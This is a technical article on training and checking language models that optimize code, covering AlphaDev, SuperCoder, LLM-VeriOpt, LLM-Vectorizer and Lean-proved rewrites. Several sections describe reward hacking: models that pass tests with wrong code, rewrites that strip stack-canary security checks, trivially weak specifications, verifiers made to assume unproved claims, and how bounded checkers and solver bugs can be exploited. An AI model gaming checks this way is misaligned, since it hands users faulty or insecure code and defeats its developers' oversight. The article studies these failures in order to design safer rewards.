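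Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with AlphaDev-S, their version of STOKE's random search adapted to sorting, and gave AlphaDev-S at least as much hardware and time. Starting from an empty program, AlphaDev-S never found the best programs for the fixed sorts and found no solution for the variable ones. AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs, while AlphaDev-S examined up to 31 trillion, about 2.6 million times as many. The difference in total computation is smaller, because AlphaDev's neural network has to do a lot of computation for each program.

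The random search did much better when it started from a near-optimal sorting network instead of an empty program, matching AlphaDev on all three fixed sorts with less computation. This comparison is more relevant in practice because an optimizer normally has a working program to start from.

AlphaDev's advantage is clearer for the variable sorts, where it found faster programs than the random search, AlphaDev-S, even when AlphaDev-S had a good starting point. But AlphaDev-S minimized program length and timed its correct programs only at the end. For VarSort5, shorter programs tended to be slower, so AlphaDev-S often favored slower programs. The result supports using a learned latency predictor, but it doesn't show how a random search would perform with the same predictor.

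### What became of the code

Marco Gelmi of DeepMind submitted the new sorting functions to LLVM in January 2022. The team had translated AlphaDev's assembly programs into C++ by hand. For five numbers, they used a 43-instruction program instead of the shortest one because it produced faster C++. The translation needed its own tests, and a reviewer on LLVM's review page wrote that the library's existing sorting tests might be "lacking quite a bit" and asked for tests with other kinds of lists and with types other than numbers.

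The proof by 13 tests also assumes that the inputs have a consistent order. A floating-point NaN is neither smaller than, larger than, nor equal to any number, so a list containing one fits none of the 13 orders. C++ requires callers to provide a consistent order, but real programs don't always do so. Dionne's *Revert the bitset sort optimization* (2023) removed a different speedup from the same library function because it could access memory outside the list when a program supplied an invalid comparison.

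LLVM's developers have since reorganized DeepMind's code. In August 2024, Klauser's *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* merged the branch-free functions with the ordinary ones, so that the compiler chooses between them by data type. The developers withdrew the change because it seemed to slow the sorting of small inputs. Klauser restored it in October, noting that it also fixed an earlier slowdown. The branch-free routines were still in the library in June 2025. The swap move survived until at least May 2024, when LLVM's routine for three elements still made one conditional swap and then applied a special step for a partly sorted list.

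## Training language models on speed with tests or proofs

AlphaDev could prove a sorting routine correct with 13 tests, but few programs can be proved correct that way. Researchers who train a language model to speed up ordinary code have to choose between tests, which miss some bugs, and equivalence checkers, which can't handle much of the code. *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses tests alone. Alex Aiken, who helped create STOKE, also worked on *SuperCoder*.

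### A reward based on nine tests

SuperCoder takes a C program and the x86 assembly that gcc produces from it at `-O3`, and writes a new assembly program. Wei and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning with this reward:

```
reward = 0                                 if any test fails
         gcc's time / the rewrite's time   if every test passes
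```

A program that doesn't assemble also earns 0. The programs came from a large collection of programming contest submissions, with 7,872 for training and 200 for evaluation. They contain loops and average about 130 lines of assembly, with about nine tests each. Many of the submissions were wrong answers to their contest problems, so Wei and colleagues ran each original program to get the expected outputs. The goal is therefore to match what the submission does, including its mistakes.

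| Model | Passed all tests | Average speedup over `gcc -O3` | Average among programs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 61.4% | 1.10 | About 1.16 |
| SuperCoder | 95.0% | 1.46 | About 1.48 |
| Claude Opus 4, without this training | 51.5% | 1.43 | About 1.83 |

The last column follows from the other two, because Wei and colleagues count a failed program as a speedup of 1 (the user can keep gcc's version). Claude Opus 4 wrote faster programs when it succeeded, but SuperCoder had the higher average speedup because it succeeded more often. Generating eight programs and keeping the fastest correct one raised SuperCoder's average to 1.93. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reported slightly higher results, with 96.0% of programs passing and a speedup of 1.47.

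SuperCoder depends heavily on having gcc's output. When Wei and colleagues gave it only the C code, none of its programs assembled. They also tried a reward that gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, but the average speedup was lower, at 1.38.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same form of reward and notes that copying the input always earns 1. This helps explain why SuperCoder's pass rate rose. Before training, the model averaged roughly 0.7 per program, so it would have done better by copying. Once a model averages more than 1, the reward lets it trade reliability for speed. A rewrite that is three times as fast when it works earns more on average than copying, even if it works only 34% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), a simple running-time reward either failed or improved efficiency while reducing correctness.

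Some of the measured speedup may be noise. Wei and colleagues timed programs with Hyperfine. When Shypula and colleagues used Hyperfine to compare pairs of identical programs, they measured an average speedup of 1.12. The untrained model's 1.10 is smaller than that, though the machines and settings differed. Counting slower programs as a speedup of 1 also biases the average upward, because timing errors can push a recorded speedup above 1 but not below it. If a copy of gcc's program is equally likely to measure 10% too fast or 10% too slow, its recorded speedup averages 1.05. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* avoids timing noise by using the gem5 simulator.

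### What nine tests can miss

Wei and colleagues cite coverage as evidence that their tests are good. The tests execute 96.2% of the lines in the evaluation programs and take 87.3% of the branches. This coverage is high, but it doesn't show which faults the tests would expose. The faulty average `(a + b) >> 1` is a single line without branches, so any one test covers it fully, whether or not the test exposes the fault. Nine tests are also few, and a program that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs passes nine random tests 39% of the time.

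The test inputs come from the AlphaCode project, where more than half of the inspected solutions that had passed a similar number of tests were wrong. The share of wrong programs is probably much lower for SuperCoder, because it starts from a working program, while AlphaCode wrote programs from a description. But the 95.0% is the share of programs that passed the tests, and nobody knows how many of those are equivalent to their targets.

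SuperCoder's programs assembled 96.0% of the time and passed their tests 95.0% of the time, so the tests rejected only about one in a hundred of the programs that assembled. Either the model rarely makes mistakes in code that assembles, or it makes mistakes that the tests don't detect. If the tests detect a mistake, the model gets no reward, and the mistake does no harm because the user keeps gcc's program. Otherwise the mistake goes unpenalized in training and reaches the user.

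Wei and colleagues relied on tests because existing checkers for assembly can't handle the control flow in these programs. Churchill and colleagues' 2019 work on loop proofs left out functions that call other functions, and contest programs call the C library to read their input and print their answers. Cost and delay are smaller obstacles. At the 2019 median of $0.45 per loop proof, checking one candidate for each training program would cost about $3,500, though longer programs would presumably cost more. Training would also have to wait for the slowest proof in each of its 492 batches, which would add three weeks at one hour per batch.

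### Is removing a security check an optimization?

Wei and colleagues compared gcc's output with the best of eight attempts by Claude Opus 4 on each evaluation program to see where the speedups came from. They sorted the changes into nine types using language models and human checks. Among the programs that passed their tests, 68.2% had reorganized loops, 45.0% had simpler arithmetic, and about a quarter had lost their stack canary. The analysis covers Claude Opus 4, not SuperCoder, so it doesn't show what training on speed does, but keeping the fastest of eight attempts does select for speed.

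A stack canary protects against buffer overflows. When a function starts, it stores a secret number on the stack between its local arrays and the address it will return to. An attacker who writes past the end of an array to change that address normally overwrites the canary first. Before returning, the function checks it, as in gcc's code for one of the examples:

```
movq 8(%rsp), %rax    load the canary from the stack
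subq %fs:40, %rax     subtract the original value
jne  .L14             if they differ, stop the program
```

Claude's version omits these lines. It also calls plain `printf` where gcc's code calls `__printf_chk`, which stops the program on some dangerous uses of `printf`.

Removing the canary changes the behavior of the target, which here is the assembly program. That program stops on an overflow, while the rewrite carries on. The removal could still be called optimization, because the canary never changes the output of a program that stays within its arrays, and a program that doesn't has undefined behavior in C. gcc's own option `-fno-stack-protector` removes canaries too, but gcc adds them only when someone has asked for them, often the Linux distribution that supplies the compiler.

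A user who doesn't want the protection can switch it off with a compiler option, so the fair baseline for the model's speedup is gcc with the protection off. For a user who wants the protection, a program without it is faulty. Removing the check probably has little effect on the reported average, because the check runs once per function call and takes only a few instructions. Wei and colleagues say it is difficult to isolate which changes produced the speedups.

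Tests on normal inputs can't detect complete removal of the canary. A test would have to overflow an array on purpose, and contest inputs stay within stated limits. But GPT-4o often left out only the code that sets up the canary, which could make programs crash and fail the tests. A model that also removes the check would pass. Training on tests would therefore teach a model to either remove the protection completely or leave it alone.

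Another of Claude's rewrites replaces a loop that counts the 1 bits in a number with the instruction `popcnt`, as STOKE did. This raises a similar question about what can be assumed about the target. By default, gcc produces code for any 64-bit x86 processor, and the earliest of these don't have `popcnt`. The rewrite is an improvement on a modern machine but would crash on those early processors, and tests run on a modern machine can't show this.

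### Checking vector loops after GPT-4 writes them

An equivalence checker can screen a language model's output without any training. In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rewrite 149 short C loops with vector instructions that handle eight integers at a time. The loops come from the suite that Churchill and colleagues used. Taneja and colleagues first compared each rewrite's output with the original's on random arrays, then sent the rewrites that matched to Alive2, the bounded checker for LLVM code.

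With up to 100 attempts per loop, GPT-4 produced a vectorized version that passed the tests for 125 of the 149 loops. Alive2 proved 57 of these correct, refuted 37 and reached no answer on 31. Of the 94 programs it could decide, 39% were wrong despite passing the tests. This rate may not apply to other tasks, because vectorization is error-prone and keeping one success from 100 attempts favors programs that pass by luck. But a model in training also makes many attempts and is rewarded for those that pass by luck.

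In one refuted rewrite, the original loop read from an array `c` only when a number in another array was zero or negative. GPT-4's version always read eight elements of `c` and discarded those it didn't need. If the program never needs `c`, the caller might pass an array that is too short, and the extra reads would be undefined behavior. The random tests always supplied valid arrays, so they couldn't reveal the fault.

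To get answers from Alive2, Taneja and colleagues had to assume that different arrays never overlap and that the number of passes through the original loop is a multiple of the vector width. Another example shows how much the second assumption matters:

```
s = 0;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) { s += 2; a[i] = s * b[i]; }
```

This loop multiplies the elements of `b` by 2, 4, 6 and so on. GPT-4's first attempt multiplied all of the first eight elements by 2 and failed the tests. Its second attempt used the right multipliers, and Alive2 proved it equivalent. But the printed program has no code for leftover elements, so if n is 10, it writes only the first eight elements of `a`.

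The check also ran the vector loop only once. A version that didn't increase the multipliers between passes would save an instruction and give correct results for the first eight elements, so Alive2 would accept it. Tests on longer arrays would reject it, which is a good reason to keep them even when a proof follows.

The proved loops ran up to 9.4 times as fast as the versions from gcc, Clang and Intel's compiler. The largest gains came from loops with complicated branches or dependencies between iterations, which compilers often don't vectorize. On simple loops, GPT-4's code was often no faster and sometimes slower.

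### Putting Alive2 inside the reward

Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, used Alive2 to train a model as well as to check its output. They trained Qwen-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to simplify unoptimized functions in LLVM's intermediate code. They used instcombine, LLVM's hand-written pass for this job, as the example for the model to imitate.

Direct training usually collapsed, because most of the model's early attempts failed the proof and gave it little to learn from. Fang and colleagues therefore collected the failures along with Alive2's error messages. They taught the model to write a candidate, predict what Alive2 would report, and correct the candidate if necessary. The main reward at this stage was

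`reward = t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b`

where t is 1 if the answer has the required format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it equivalent, m is 1 if it exactly matches instcombine's output, and b measures its similarity to that output on a scale from 0 to 1. A well-formatted wrong answer earns between 1 and 2, a proved one at least 2, and an exact match 4. The similarity term gives the model some guidance while it is still getting most answers wrong, but it can never lift a wrong answer above a proved one.

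The last stage drops the comparison with instcombine and rewards speed. If Alive2 proves the rewrite and it is u times as fast as the original, with u above 1, the reward is

`min(1, (u − 1) / (U − 1))^γ`

and otherwise it is 0. U is a speedup that instcombine exceeds on only a fifth of the training functions, and γ is a constant above 1 that favors larger gains. With U = 3 and γ = 2, for example, a speedup of 2 earns 0.25, and any speedup of 3 or more earns 1. Unlike SuperCoder's reward, this one pays nothing for copying the input, and it also has a ceiling. A spectacular speedup is therefore worth no more than a good one, which reduces the incentive to look for loopholes.

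| Result on 4,386 test functions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent, changed | 16.4% | 88.3% |
| Proved equivalent, copied from the input | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| Valid code, refuted | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| Undecided | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The first column shows why a proof rate means little without a measure of improvement. Before training, Alive2 approved 73.2% of the model's answers, but most of those were copies. Training greatly increased the share of useful rewrites. The share of valid but wrong ones also rose slightly, perhaps because the model was attempting more.

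The trained model's functions were 2.30 times as fast as the unoptimized versions on average, compared with 2.39 times for instcombine. The model did better than instcombine on 20.1% of functions and worse on 22.6%. One function stored zeros in both halves of a structure and read them back. Instcombine kept the stores and the read, while the model reduced the function to returning 0. Using the model's version only where it was better gave a 17% gain over instcombine alone.

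These speedups are estimates. Fang and colleagues added up LLVM's latency figure for each instruction, so the body of a loop counts once however often it runs. They consider this adequate for small local changes but not for loop transformations. The baseline is also weak. In SuperCoder's evaluation set, gcc's `-O3` programs ran 2.65 times as fast as unoptimized ones, so a program 2.30 times as fast as its unoptimized version would still be slower than the `-O3` code SuperCoder starts from.

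The undecided rate is low partly because of how Fang and colleagues chose the functions. They trained only on functions of at most 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) for which Alive2 could prove instcombine's output correct, and they built the test set in much the same way. They found a couple of test cases in which Alive2 gave the wrong result, probably because of its limited ability to handle loops.

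### Rewards that can pay for wrong answers

A checker in the reward doesn't protect correctness if the model can earn points for speed even when the check fails. In *E3-Rewrite*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to speed up SQL database queries. Their reward is a weighted sum of scores for whether the query runs, whether it is equivalent to the original, and how much it reduces the database's cost estimate.

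Suppose the three weights are equal. A copy of the original query scores 2, with one point for running and one for being equivalent. A query that returns no rows and takes almost no time also scores nearly 2, with one point for running and almost one for speed. If speed had more weight, the wrong query could score higher than the copy. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by training first on correctness alone and adding the speed score later, occasionally returning to the first stage. SuperCoder and LLM-VeriOpt avoid it by giving no credit for speed unless the program passes the check.

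Xu and colleagues also treat undecided cases more generously. They use a formal checker for SQL first, but if it can't decide, a language model judges whether the queries are equivalent. If that is inconclusive too, the system runs both queries on sample databases and accepts the rewrite when the results match. The model being trained may earn the full equivalence score without a proof, most often on queries that are hard to check. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites T-LLM, a system for ordinary code that also combines a checker with a language-model judge and had a reported false acceptance rate of 33.8%.

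Xu and colleagues report that their method produces queries that run up to 25.6% faster than those of the leading alternatives, and up to 24.4% more rewrites that pass their strict equivalence test. A reward that weighted correctness and speed properly might do better, but they describe the two signals as hard to balance from the start.

### Asking the model for the proof

Ye and colleagues avoid the limits of automatic checkers by having a coding agent write the proof. The agent works in Lean, a language that can both run programs and check proofs. It must supply a faster function and a proof that this function gives the same output as the original on every input. The proof can cover loops and recursion without an unrolling limit, so the agent can change the whole algorithm. In one case, it replaced an exponential-time search with a method that stores and reuses partial results.

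The agents improved 156 of 189 small functions. The geometric mean speedup over the best proved versions was 1.85, but the median was 1.12, so a few very large gains account for much of the mean. Ye and colleagues didn't train a model on this task, but they argue that the task would suit training because every existing function comes with its specification.

Few real applications are written in Lean, so agents also translated 17 applications into it from C, C++, Go and Rust. Ye and colleagues checked the translations only by comparing their behavior with that of the originals on test inputs. The proofs start from the Lean version, so they can't detect a mistake in the translation. They also don't cover input, output or calls to code in other languages. The proved rewrites made 47 of 51 application tasks faster, by a geometric mean of 12% across all 51. These speedups are relative to the translated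 programs, and they report only 15 of the 92 rewritten functions as faster than functions in the originals.

### What each approach gives up

| System | Code handled | Proved | Refuted or invalid | Undecided | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCoder | Whole programs, about 130 lines of assembly | 0% | 5.0% | 95.0% (passed tests) | 1.46 over `gcc -O3`, measured |
| LLM-Vectorizer | Short C loops | 38.2% | 40.9% | 20.8% | Up to 9.4 over compilers, measured on proved loops |
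| LLM-VeriOpt | LLVM functions of up to 2,048 tokens | 89.9% | 8.4% | 1.5% | 2.30 over unoptimized code, estimated |
| Ye and colleagues, small functions | Lean functions | 82.5% | – | – | 1.85 over the original, measured |

The speedups can't be ranked because their baselines differ so much. The proofs also differ in strength, since Lean's cover every input while those for LLM-Vectorizer cover one pass of the vector loop.

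Because it relies only on tests, SuperCoder can work on complete programs and learn from how fast they actually run compared with a strong compiler's output. The tradeoff is that Wei and colleagues can't know how often the optimized programs are wrong. Adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't restore the missing stack canaries.

A system that requires a proof discards every good rewrite that its checker can't confirm. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) says many of a language model's optimizations go unused because checkers are limited and unreliable, and it proposes adding checks while the program runs. Requiring a proof can also encourage conservative rewrites. It did so in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026), where a trained model had to try again whenever Alive2 rejected its output. The model didn't outperform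 the hand-written optimizer it learned from.

A model that optimizes LLVM's intermediate code, as LLM-VeriOpt does, can't delete stack canary instructions, because LLVM adds them later, when it turns that code into machine code. The model could still remove the attribute that tells LLVM to protect a function, and comparing the function's results before and after wouldn't reveal the removal.

A model can also exploit a bounded checker, which would accept a rewrite that stops a loop after the last pass it checks. LLM-VeriOpt's training gives the model little incentive to look for such rewrites, because it concentrates on local simplifications and its latency estimate ignores how many times a loop runs. If the reward used measured run times, as SuperCoder's does, a model could be rewarded for a thousandfold speedup by stopping after one pass of a loop that should run a thousand times.

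## Building a training reward from these checks

STOKE's cost function only guides the search, and a separate validator determines which programs are accepted. Schkufza and colleagues could therefore let the search pass through wrong programs on its way to a faster correct one. In reinforcement learning, the reward both guides the search and determines which attempts count as good, and training then makes the model more likely to write code like those attempts.

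This makes a false accept more harmful. A mistake by STOKE's validator gives the user one wrong program, but if the checker behind a reward makes the same mistake, the model may learn a shortcut and use it in programs that weren't in the training set. STOKE can also add a counterexample to its tests and continue, whereas developers who find a learned shortcut have to train it away or return to an earlier version of the model.

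Developers can restore part of the separation by checking the finished model's output more strictly than the reward did. If the model has learned a shortcut, the stricter check will usually reject the code that uses it, which wastes an attempt but keeps the code from reaching users. Using the same check in both places gives less protection, because training has already favored code that gets past it.

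A sensible order for the reward is to fix the specification, run cheap tests, call the equivalence checker, measure speed, and then pay.

### Fixing the specification and testing

The old program is the optimizer's specification, so the model must not be able to change it. Ye and colleagues check each proof in a fresh copy of the repository, which prevents an agent from altering the reference program, adding axioms or substituting different compiled code.

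In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs together with their proofs. Their system extracts the specification from each submitted program and penalizes any difference from the one it supplied. It also counts the proof obligations (the separate facts that need proof) before the attempt starts, because otherwise a model could raise its score by adding trivial facts and proving them.

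Fast tests come next, before the slow checker, as in STOKE. Passing tests alone is not enough. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU kernels an optimization system had accepted. Developers should also test the reward itself. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes fuzzing the reward code before training starts. One fault it considers is accepting a program's printed output as evidence that the program works.

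### What to pay for "unknown"

The checker may fail to reach an answer even on easy code. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) reports that Alive2 validated 20 of 30 loop-free, fixed-width LLVM transformations.

Suppose that copying the target earns 1, a proved rewrite earns its speedup, and a refuted rewrite earns 0. The model can write a modest rewrite that the checker always proves, or attempt something more ambitious that the checker settles only half the time. The table shows the average pay under four treatments of "unknown":

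| Pay for "unknown" | Correct, 1.2x, always proved | Correct, 2x, settled half the time | Wrong, apparent 10x, settled half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Baseline (1, as for a copy) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Half the gain | 1.2 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Full speedup | 1.2 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Giving zero reward to rewrites the checker can't settle teaches the model to write only code that is easy to prove correct. The 2x rewrite then gets no more reward than a copy of the original, although it is correct and much faster than the modest rewrite. It becomes the better choice only if the checker settles more than 60% of such rewrites. Ye and colleagues note that proofs can push agents toward simple implementations.

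Giving "unknown" answers the baseline reward of 1 lowers that threshold to 20%. The wrong rewrite still earns less than a copy, and even a kind of mistake that the checker never settled would earn only as much as a copy. This reward makes sense only if the user also receives the target whenever the answer is "unknown". Wei and colleagues assume the same for SuperCoder's failed programs when they report its speedup. However, a model that can't beat the target has no reason to avoid code that takes up the checker's time. A reward slightly below 1 would discourage this.

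Partial credit and full credit both give the wrong rewrite the highest reward of the three. They also train the model to prefer mistakes that the checker can't settle, because refuted mistakes earn nothing.

Another way to handle "unknown" is to make it rarer. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model only to write proofs, then used it to replace the proof in each submission while leaving the program unchanged. In the test episodes where this helper returned a verdict, it raised the share of verified programs from 61.9% to 72.3%. The reward used the better of the two scores, so a poor proof from the helper did not lower the main model's reward. A helper like this could reduce the pressure on an optimizer to write code that is easy to prove.

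### Gates, penalties and partial credit

A hard gate gives no reward for speed unless the rewrite passes the check. A weighted penalty subtracts a fixed amount when the check detects an error, but a large speedup can outweigh it if the speed reward has no limit. With a penalty of 10, GPT-5.5's false ReLU kernel would still score 364 for its apparent speedup of 374 times. If the reward caps speedup at U, a penalty larger than U − 1 ensures that any rewrite with a detected error scores below an unchanged copy of the original program. The gate is simpler because it has no penalty to adjust.

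A strict gate can leave a model with nothing to learn from if every attempt fails. Ma and colleagues therefore gave partial credit:

```
score = share of obligations proved
        + 2 if the whole program verifies honestly
        - 1 if the specification changed
        - 3 if the program assumes what it should prove
```

The share is a weighted average over different kinds of obligation. An honest but incomplete proof scores between 0 and 1, and a complete proof scores at least 2. A submission that changes the specification also forfeits the bonus, so it scores at most 0. A proof that assumes its conclusion scores −2 or less, which is worse than the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

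The largest model's success rate at writing both code and proof in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. It reached 71.0% with an all-or-nothing reward under the same conditions. The difference was small when the model had to write only the proof (76.7% against 75.2%).

Partial credit is less useful for optimization, because the model can always pass by copying the target, and adding partial credit lowered SuperCoder's speedup. A model can also learn to pursue partial credit instead of a full pass. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that drifted toward templates that compiled but didn't verify, because compiling earned part of the reward.

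### Measuring speed and capping the pay

Speed matters only for rewrites that have passed the check, so timing can come last. Ye and colleagues timed each old and new version in nine paired trials, alternated their order, and hid the timing inputs from the model. Hiding the inputs is essential when tests are the only check, since a model with access to them can store the answers. When a proof covers every input, a model with access to the timing inputs could still tune the code to run fast on them, but the results would be correct.

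A cap on speedup changes what the model learns from a false accept. Both SuperCoder and Ma and colleagues' system used GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same task:

`advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation`

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group of eight contains six copies of the target, one correct rewrite that is twice as fast, and one false accept with an apparent speedup of 100:

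| Cap on speedup | Each copy | Correct 2x rewrite | False accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.38 | −0.35 | 2.65 |
| 3 | −0.54 | 0.90 | 2.33 |
| 2 | −0.58 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

Without a cap, the false accept raises the group's mean so much that training discourages the correct rewrite. A cap fixes this, but the false accept still earns at least as much as the correct rewrite. A cap also removes the incentive for very large genuine gains, such as the speedup of over 4,000 times that Ye and colleagues' agent achieved by replacing an exponential search. A higher cap is safer when the checker gives full proofs than when it relies on tests.

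### Picking the fastest of many

Choosing the fastest accepted program makes rare errors much more common in the final output. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is wrong, passes the tests and looks faster than any correct sample. The chance that the fastest of n independent samples is wrong is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

Now add a sound checker that settles half of all samples, whether they are right or wrong. If the user accepts unsettled samples on their tests alone, one sample in 2,000 is still a false accept:

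| Samples | Tests only | Checker, "unknown" accepted | Checker, "unknown" rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 0 |

The last column applies to both zero and baseline rewards, as long as the user keeps the target when nothing faster has a proof. Among eight correct rewrites, the chance that the checker settles none is 1 in 256, so rejecting "unknown" results often does little harm. It does more harm when the task is hard to check, because all eight may then remain unsettled.

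Crediting unproved rewrites with half their gain offers little protection during selection. An unproved rewrite with an apparent speedup of 10 scores 5.5 and beats a proved one that is twice as fast as the original. If the apparent speedup of unproved rewrites is capped at 3, they score at most 2, so any proved rewrite more than twice as fast as the original beats them.

The 39% also assumes that the checker settles wrong samples as often as correct ones. If all the wrong samples are in the unsettled half, accepting "unknown" leaves the figure at 63%. Training can push a model toward mistakes the checker can't settle, because those are the only mistakes that earn a reward.

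Training also involves far more than 1,000 samples. At this rate, eight attempts at each of SuperCoder's 7,872 training programs would produce about 63 false accepts in a single pass through the data, and each would probably have the highest reward in its group.

### How the checker itself fails

The zeros in the last column depend on a sound checker, but the SMT solvers behind most checkers have had many bugs. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) reports that a year of fuzzing Z3 and CVC4 found 819 unique bugs confirmed by the developers, including 184 soundness bugs. Some of the bugs affected the fixed-width arithmetic that equivalence checkers use. In *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020), Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues reported 29 critical bugs in seven solvers.

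More recent counts are lower, but the problem remains. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) reported 45 bugs in Z3 and in cvc5, the successor to CVC4. Most were crashes, and four were soundness bugs. Three of the Z3 bugs had been present for over six years. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) describes another soundness bug in Z3, triggered by a formula that combined integer arithmetic with a cosine.

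These counts overstate the danger because some soundness bugs make a solver report a counterexample that doesn't exist, and running both programs on that input exposes the mistake. A false accept happens only when the solver wrongly reports that no counterexample exists. The bugs are also rare. Sun and colleagues generated about ten million formulas, and only 727 triggered one. But training reinforces any program that a bug lets through, whereas a fuzzer doesn't favor formulas that trigger bugs until it finds some.

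A correct solver can still give a wrong answer if the description of the instructions is wrong, as in the 11 cases that Minotaur's developers found. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) inserted 18 deliberate mistakes into a program that reads formulas about machine words and floating-point numbers. The original tests missed 15 of them, including one that swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". It took 101 new tests to catch all 18. Running accepted rewrites on real hardware is therefore useful even after a proof.

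A model can exploit a weak specification even when the solver and the instruction descriptions are correct. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model that wrote specifications for existing code learned to earn the reward by making them trivial to satisfy. The remedy was to reward specifications at least as strong as a reference. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, the model sometimes returned a constant that met a weak requirement, or called a supplied helper function that already contained the answer. Using the old program as the specification prevents the model from passing with such a constant, provided that the comparison covers every effect that matters.

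Models have also exploited features of the verifier. Philipp cites one system whose model learned to make the verifier assume claims that needed proof, and another in which a safety filter rejected 12% of the proposed proofs. These cases involved documented commands, which an audit can look for. A solver bug would be harder to detect because the proof would look normal.

### Checking the solver's proof

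A proof certificate removes most of the need to trust the solver. The solver writes down its reasoning, and a much smaller program checks each step. For example, these four statements can't all be true:

```
1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y
```

The first step of the certificate uses statements 1 and 2 to show that x is true, because if x were false, statement 1 would require y to be true and statement 2 would require it to be false. The second step cites statements 3 and 4, which contradict each other once x is true. The checker only has to follow the cited statements, so it needs no search and can be small enough to have its own machine-checked proof, as CompCert's main stages do. In an equivalence query, the statements encode the assumption that the two programs differ on some input, so the contradiction shows that they don't.

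Philipp used AI agents to extend Z3 so that it writes certificates, and to build verified checkers for them. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries produced while verifying 20 Rust packages. Checking took about 22 minutes, compared with 23 for the verification. All the packages came from Philipp's own project, so the result doesn't show how many queries from other code would pass.

An equivalence checker for machine code would also need features that this test barely covered. Only 16 of the 3,726 queries used fixed-width machine words. In a separate set of 81 such queries, the system certified 80 and correctly rejected the other one. It doesn't certify queries that use the solver's built-in theory of arrays, a common way to model memory.

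Certificate checkers can have bugs too. Philipp found three existing checkers that accepted false proofs. A certificate may also prove the wrong thing. A solver called Sundance ignored commands that limited where an assumption applied, so it produced a valid proof of a different problem. The certificate checker should therefore read the original query itself. Even then, it can't detect a mistake in translating the program into that query.

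The software around the checker also needs protection. When Philipp attacked the system, the verified checkers rejected every false proof, but the tools that protected specifications and enforced the rules had six gaps. One let a modified program print "verified" after the checker had rejected the proof. Philipp closed all six, but the tools still ran under the same user account as the agents. In a training system, the specification, checker and reward code should be kept where the model has no permission to change them.

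A rejected certificate should count as "unknown", because the certificate may be incomplete even when the rewrite is correct. If certifying every attempt takes too much compute, developers can start with those that claim the largest speedups, since a false accept among them would have the most influence on training.
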